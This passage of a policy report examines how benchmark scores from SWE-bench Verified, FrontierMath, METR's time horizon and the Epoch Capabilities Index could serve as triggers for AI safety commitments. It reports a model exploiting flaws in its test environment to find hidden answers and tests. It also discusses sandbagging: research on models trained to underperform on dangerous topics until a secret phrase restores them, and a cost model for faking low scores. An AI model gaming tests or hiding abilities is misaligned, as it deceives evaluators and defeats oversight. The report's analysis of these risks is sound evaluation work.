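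The Llama 4 release also produced a small example of measurement drift. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an index, began accepting multiple-choice answers in a format it had previously marked wrong. This raised the score of Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43. If a commitment had set its limit at 40, the change in marking alone would have put Meta over it.

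### Faulty questions and remembered answers in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly for safety purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked it to the company's Preparedness Framework, in which a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the project's code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fixed code passes tests that the model cannot see.

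OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the questions were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those audited. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write.

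About 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside information, a perfect programmer without it would score only about 84 per cent.

However, all three models that OpenAI tested had been trained on at least part of the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score.

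The faulty tests lowered scores and the remembered answers raised them, and nobody could work out the size of either effect from the final score. A model relying on skill alone would have had almost no chance of reaching a safety threshold of 85 per cent, so a model that crossed it would probably have done so by remembering answers.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified and was also one of the companies that a commitment based on it would have bound. It withdrew its support for the benchmark in a blog post. It had good reasons, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of leaked answers. But 80 per cent on the old test does not correspond to any known score on the new one, so a commitment that relied on the old test would have needed a fallback agreed in advance.

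### From 5 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months

Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, private to prevent the answers from leaking. The hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, or 40 of the 41 private problems then in use. AI models had by then solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

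The leading models went from well below 50 per cent to nearly full marks within months, but a company that had set a threshold at 50 per cent in 2025 might have expected to have years to prepare its safeguards.

FrontierMath itself also changed. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with because they increasingly exceeded the old limit. In January 2026 it corrected the scores for two problems. Its earlier article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* mentioned known errors in 2 per cent of problems and used 10 per cent as a cautious estimate. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The June revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors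 in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

If a third of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 67 per cent. A trigger set at 80 per cent could not go off until someone corrected the test, and it might then go off overnight. Epoch AI handled the errors openly, with version numbers and a public log, and reran selected models after the text limit changed, but it still could not keep the meaning of a score constant for one year.

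Once a test is saturated, it can't measure further progress. METR's set of timed tasks has reached a similar ceiling. Epoch AI's new test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, is much harder. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra, which had scored near the top of another test, solved 3 per cent, and four other AI systems solved none. Weak and moderately strong models can all score zero on a test this hard, just as the strongest models can all get full marks on an easier one, so a long-lived commitment would need several tests of overlapping difficulty.

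### When a high score becomes expensive

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page opens with scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test of reasoning. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software that connects every developer's model to the test, and needed a custom adapter to come close to full marks. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores are genuine. If a safety duty began at 80 per cent, OpenAI would have a reason to show customers the higher score and regulators the lower one. A commitment therefore has to specify the software, time and tools that a model gets. Counting the best reproducible result would be safer, because a score is only a lower bound on ability.

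A developer that wanted a low score could get one in several ways. It could test 27 versions privately and release the lowest-scoring one, which would lower its rating by about as much as Meta could have raised its own. It could keep the model to itself, since Arena lists only models that the public can use or soon will. It could also submit the model late or let its servers respond slowly. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, most such failures counted as wrong answers, and the final score was 2 per cent. There is no sign that xAI wanted this result, but a developer that runs the servers can influence how often they fail.

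A low score could also come from the model underperforming. Researchers have prompted and trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their usual scores elsewhere. In some experiments, a secret phrase restored the model's full ability. A company could therefore keep a model's impressive mathematics scores and lower only the score that triggers a duty. Evaluators also often find current models writing in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Gemini's recall of a SWE-bench problem from its number suggests that well-known public benchmarks are especially easy to recognise. This evidence doesn't show that commercial models are underperforming on public benchmarks today, when developers have little reason to want that.

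The commercial value of high scores offers some protection. Suppose that a score above the threshold would bring a developer extra profit B, that crossing it would impose a duty costing C, and that a developer caught faking a low score would lose F, with probability p. Faking pays if

C > B + pF.

Suppose a high score is worth $200 million to a developer but triggers a three-month delay costing $1 billion, while faking a low score carries a 20 per cent chance of detection and a loss of $2 billion if detected. The expected cost of faking is $600 million ($200 million plus 20 per cent of $2 billion), which is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer gains by faking. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost rises to $1.2 billion and the developer loses by faking. If the high score triggered only a review costing $50 million, the developer would want the high score even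 without any risk of punishment. A cheap duty is therefore much less vulnerable to sandbagging than an expensive one.

B also depends on which skill is being tested. Customers pay for models that write good software, and few of them choose a model for its knowledge of virology. A developer that faked a low programming score would lose its best advertisement, while a low virology score might do it no harm and could even improve its reputation. Marketing therefore discourages developers from faking low scores on broad measures of ability more than on tests for dangerous knowledge. It discourages neither if the company makes its money by using the model internally.

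A score's advertising value comes mostly from beating rivals, whereas the duty depends on an absolute level. If the threshold is 80 and the best rival has 77, a developer that scores 79 can advertise the top score without triggering the duty. Scores would then tend to gather just below the threshold. Binding every company to the same threshold, though otherwise desirable, would make this worse, because no company would lose customers by stopping at 79 if no rival advertised a score above 80.

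### Who pays the publisher

An outside publisher can also have its own interests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a 50-question holdout. The funding became widely known only around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal.

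The withheld questions allow a rough check on that promise. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should do better on those than on the rest. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of OpenAI's 28 problems and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each withheld problem in Tier 4 is worth 5 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a moderate amount of cheating. If the scores triggered safety commitments, Epoch AI would also have to watch for models doing worse on the problems their developer had seen, because a developer that knew the questions could arrange for its model to fail them.

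xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the 2 per cent score, which cannot have pleased its client. That is good evidence of independence while developers want high scores. If a high score triggered a costly duty, a low score would be just what the client had hoped to buy.

Arena depends on developers to supply the new models that attract visitors. It gives them conversations from tests of their unreleased models, and they can use those conversations for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That may well be true, but a publisher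 that needs the leading companies' cooperation would find it hard to publish a score that stopped one of them from selling its product.

Some banks manipulated Libor, an interest rate that was set from their own submissions and in which they had a direct stake. AI developers have less direct control over their scores because they do not usually submit them to Epoch AI or Arena themselves, but they can still influence a publisher through money, early access and knowledge of the questions. On its *FrontierMath* page for open problems, Epoch AI offers the programs that check solutions for a fee and promises uniform terms with no exclusive deals. These terms prevent one developer from buying an advantage over the others, but Epoch AI could still get some of its income from the companies whose commitments its scores would trigger.

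## METR's time horizon as a trigger

Most benchmarks score models out of 100 and eventually saturate. METR instead reports a 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The scale has no upper end, and "a day's work for a programmer" probably means more to a legislator than 81 per cent on a programming test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it suits a commitment about automated AI research much better than one about biological weapons.

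### How METR calculates the horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours give a length of √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task, someone with relevant expertise estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

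METR fits a curve to the results for each model. The formula, which METR (2026) set out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the passes and fails. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

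The slope can be very gentle. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tabulates METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, Opus 4.6 has a 46 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task, compared with 50 per cent for a model with a horizon of exactly 16 hours. A commitment with a 16-hour limit would treat the two models quite differently, although their chances of completing such a task differ by only four percentage points.

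METR calculates the 95 per cent interval by resampling. It groups similar tasks into families and draws a new set of families at random from the originals, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the resulting horizons as the interval. To stop large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

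METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A model with a 12-hour horizon does not work unattended for 12 hours, since models usually finish several times faster than people. Nor does it have an even chance of success on each task of that length. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the figures, reports that GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

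### Claude Mythos Preview and a 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was about as high as its existing task set could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR has since warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reported that METR would not give precise estimates above that level. However, the data file behind the page contains a point estimate of about 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview.

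Suppose a company had promised to lock down its model weights once a model reached a horizon of 16 hours. Whether the promise took effect would depend on which of METR's numbers the commitment used:

| Model | Point estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Triggered by point estimate? | Triggered by lower bound? | Triggered by upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | No | No | No |
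| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | No | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the upper-bound rule, the company must act unless the data make a 16-hour horizon unlikely. This cautious rule would have required action over Opus 4.6 in February. But an upper bound can be high just because METR has too few long tasks. Opus 4.6 has a higher upper bound than Mythos Preview, although METR estimates that Mythos Preview is more capable.

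A lower-bound rule requires strong evidence that a model is over the limit, and METR's task set could hardly supply it. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours when METR wrote its March note. After joining METR, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels at the current range". A company could have kept building better models for months without triggering the rule.

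The choice of bound also affects whether developers want METR's measurements to be precise. Under a lower-bound rule, a company benefits from imprecise measurement and has no reason to help METR build longer tasks. Under an upper-bound rule, the company has a reason to help, because a more precise test can clear a harmless model.

### A model that cheated on the tasks

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and could not produce a figure it considered robust. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

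METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave the model a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 because little data remained on the longest tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Whether the model exceeded a 16-hour limit on the point estimate would therefore have depended on how METR marked cheating.

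Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do. As a safety rule it is perverse, because a model that cheats more scores lower and may avoid the safeguards. Undetected cheating raises the score and may trigger them. Metavert, citing METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

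Although the measurement failed, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it meant relying partly on numbers from the company whose model METR was assessing. A commitment with no agreed fallback would probably also end up relying partly on the developer's numbers.

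### How far the frontier moves before publication

A publication delay matters more when capabilities grow quickly. If the horizon of the best models doubles every D months and the publisher takes L months to report it, then by publication the best models have reached

2^(L/D)

times the published figure. With a doubling time of four months and a delay of three, the factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. A published horizon of 10 hours would mean that the newest models were already at about 17, and so over a 16-hour limit. To allow for the delay, the commitment would need a limit of about 9.5 hours.

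Safeguards also take time to build. If the company needs another four months after publication, the factor rises to 2^1.75, or about 3.4, and the limit has to fall to 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached that level by November 2025. The calculation applies to the newer models that companies train in the meantime, since the model METR tested does not improve.

METR says that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious successes. Its delays have varied widely. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came out in February 2026, and METR added Opus that month but Gemini only on 15 April. METR has limited staff and does not promise complete coverage, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a figure. When Metavert checked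 the page on 6 October, METR had logged no update for five months. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in that period.

A commitment that refers to METR's page therefore has to state what happens when METR hasn't published a figure for a model. If a missing figure counts as below the limit, the company benefits whenever METR is too busy to measure its model. If it counts as above, a staff shortage at METR, a nonprofit, could delay the company's product.

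### Revised tasks and corrected scores

METR (2026) replaced its original task set in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and models could cheat on others too easily. METR also moved to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. The same models then received new scores:

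| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so METR had not contradicted itself, but the changes would still have caused problems for a company using a fixed limit. The new estimate would have put GPT-5 over a three-hour limit months after customers began using it. If the limit were 16 hours and applied to the upper bound of the confidence interval, Opus 4.5 would have dropped below it. Its upper bound fell from 21 hours to 12, mainly because the larger set of long tasks made the estimate more precise. The company could then have lifted its safeguards without changing the model.

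METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had scores under the old method, partly because some of the others were no longer available. A commitment that defined its limit relative to an older model, such as "ten times the horizon of GPT-3.5", might have lost its reference point.

METR made another correction on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat, which overstated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. Opus 4.6, which METR had added on 20 February at about 14.5 hours, fell to about 12. A company with a limit of 13 hours would have been over it for eleven days because of a statistical error.

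The fitting method can also lower a model's time horizon when its performance improves. METR's note describes an experiment in which its researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's results on easy tasks and left those on hard tasks unchanged, yet its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without careless failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length. A developer could therefore bring a model below a 10-hour limit by making it more reliable on short tasks.

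### Uncertain human times and a narrow set of tasks

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain. METR estimated that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert guesses within a factor of four. Guesses are most common for the longest tasks, where a trigger for advanced models would need good data. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

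Critics disagree about whether the measured horizons are too high or too low. METR's researcher thought that noise in the task lengths probably inflated the horizons of the best models, and that correcting it would lower them by perhaps 30 per cent, though anything from no reduction to 60 per cent was possible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounts for people who tried a task and failed, which raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR leaves these people out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from 7 to 37 hours.

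The growth rate was much more stable in that reanalysis, with the doubling time changing by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth rate stays the same. A commitment could therefore require action when the doubling time falls below, for example, two months. But estimating a growth rate takes several models and many months, and the estimate also depends on the tasks. METR's January revision shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

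In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested METR's assumption that difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They refitted METR's data for 26 models without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption roughly held. The finding weakens claims about the progress of older models more than it weakens a limit of several hours, although few long tasks were available to test the assumption at that length.

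A few tasks can also change a score a lot. Leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of METR's tasks that are public makes little difference for most models, but it cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from about five machine-learning tasks in which the model had to make something run better or faster. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 was good at such tasks in general. Even so, including or excluding these few tasks determines whether the model exceeds a 10-hour limit.

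METR warns against treating the horizon as a measure of ordinary work. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work. The human comparison also favours the models, because the people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

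### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

METR knew early in 2026 that it was running out of difficult tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, described even the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated". It also reported that METR's trials of how much AI speeds up programmers had become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld the jobs where they expected AI to help most, so the trials probably understated the speedup.

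On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Its new task set includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 16-hour limit written in the spring would have been well behind the frontier by the end of the year.

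The update also included tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers marked them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models were worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. OpenAI likewise found that its models did worse on real jobs from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

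This matters for a commitment about automated AI research, which involves choosing promising questions as well as writing code. A model could pass a limit of 40 hours on checkable tasks and still be a poor researcher. Or it could speed up research dramatically despite its weak judgement, by doing the coding while people chose the questions. A limit on the time horizon cannot distinguish these cases. Adding the judgement tasks might help, but METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. An index that combines many benchmarks does not need human timings, but Nguyen and Fithian note that its scale is harder to interpret.

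### Models that only the developer can use

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. A trigger tied to these published figures will therefore usually come too late for anything that happens before release, such as the theft of a model's weights or its use in the company's own research. According to Metavert, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* estimated that the best public models had time horizons of about 12 hours from mid-February to mid-March 2026, and that companies' best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. METR's public page showed no figure that high until May.

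An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. METR has tested unreleased models several times, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it free access to models. Early access can remove most of the delay, because testing can finish by the day of release. It also gives METR information that no customer has. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

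Confidentiality agreements have limited what METR could publish. In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, under an agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, and its GPT-5.6 Sol report carried the same notice. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". A company that can block the publication of a score can also prevent a trigger based on that score from taking effect. A workable commitment would have to require the developer to give METR access before release and let it publish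 the figure whatever it was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked directly at how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, which a time horizon can only suggest. METR also obtained better terms for this study. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Newsroom America summarised the result as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

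METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Outsiders can recalculate a time horizon from METR's public data, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they cannot do the same with a redacted assessment. A commitment could rely on the evaluator's conclusion instead of a published number, but this would require much more trust in the evaluator. More disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

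## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a trigger

METR's tasks stopped separating the best models in 2026, as many ordinary benchmarks had before them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one score for each model. Epoch AI can add harder tests when models outgrow the old ones, so the scale has no upper limit. The index can also be updated quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model had set a record of 174. By contrast, METR's page had gone five months without an update that year.

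### How many tests become one score

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Every AI model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI instead infers difficulty from the scores, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them at once.

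Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI sets visual puzzles.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose a new model scores 59 per cent on WeirdML and 48 per cent on ARC-AGI. The first score implies a capability of 150 and the second implies 145. If the two tests are equally noisy, each is weighted roughly by the square of its slope, so ARC-AGI gets about seven times the weight of WeirdML and the combined estimate is about 145.6. A developer that wanted a low index score would therefore get most of the reduction by underperforming on a few tests with steep slopes.

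Models that have taken both an old test and a new one make it possible to place the two tests on the same scale. Suppose all slopes are 0.1 and an old test has a difficulty of 130. Model A scores 27 per cent on it, which puts A at 120. Model B scores 88 per cent, which puts B at 150. B then scores only 27 per cent on a new test, so the new test has a difficulty of 160. Model C takes only the new test and scores 50 per cent, which puts C at 160. C is 40 points above A, although they have no test in common.

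This is how the index can continue after its tests saturate, which Epoch AI says they tend to do within one to three years. But an error in one link affects every score above it. If B had scored 92 per cent on the old test, B and C would both be more than 4 points higher on the index.

Like Arena, Epoch AI has to choose a zero point. It also has to choose the size of a unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the expected scores the same. It makes both choices by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at a limit of 165 would therefore lead GPT-5 by three quarters as much as GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI warns that these calibration points "may be revisited".

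### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a new Bayesian method for the index. The September scores had come with 500 versions of the index, each fitted to a random resample of the data, to show the uncertainty in the scores. The new method starts from deliberately vague assumptions about each model's capability and uses the benchmark results to calculate how probable each possible value is. The published score is the average of the resulting distribution, and the interval covers its middle 90 per cent.

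*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as tied for first. With the new method, Bogaart and colleagues could estimate a 72 per cent probability that Astra is the more capable model. A commitment could use such probabilities directly, for example by requiring action once there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is over the limit. Whoever writes the commitment would then have to decide openly how many false alarms to accept.

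Epoch AI also recalculated the scores of older models. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Smaller changes happen all the time, because the software fits every model and benchmark together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier table and 153.06 in the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September, before the change of method. The upper end of its interval fell from 158.38 to 155.05. A company that had promised to act when the upper end passed 157 would have had to act under the first table but not under the second.

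The new method's formula also cannot handle a score of exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI lowers such scores to 99.9. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected within two weeks that the choice of cut-off affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 per cent implies a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent implies only 22. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but perfect scores are most common among the models that a safety limit is meant to cover.

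A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 per cent to receive an index score. The most capable model is the most likely to be excluded for scoring above 90 per cent on nearly every benchmark. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding hard enough benchmarks, and a commitment needs a rule for a model whose results are too high for it to receive an index score.

### Anthropic's version and the search for acceleration

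In April 2026 Anthropic began including its own version of the index, the AECI, in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the first of these cards, Anthropic calculates the AECI with an adapted copy of Epoch AI's software. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the public data with the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. Anthropic published the scores only as a graph, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The AECI is not an external metric, because Anthropic chooses the tests and calculates the scores.

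Anthropic used the index to look for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. If it was, new models should score above the trend line for earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that line was fitted to eight leading Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6 and rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, which is within the normal error. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine days earlier, scored about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

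The company's threshold for automated research depends on such a comparison. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

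Even the first condition is hard to judge from a graph. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic split the trend in two and compared the slopes. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Opus 4.5, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Opus 4.6, a ratio of 4.28. Moving the split was enough to take the ratio from below the twofold threshold to more than double it. The higher ratio also rests almost entirely on one new model. Opus 4.7's score could not correct this, because the calculation uses only models that set a new record and Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

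Epoch AI's public scores have the same problem. Epoch AI first estimated that progress had accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. In its September 2026 analysis, the best models improved by 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year afterwards. The later analysis left out models from before 2023 and divided the rest by type, which was enough to move the estimated acceleration from below a twofold threshold to above it.

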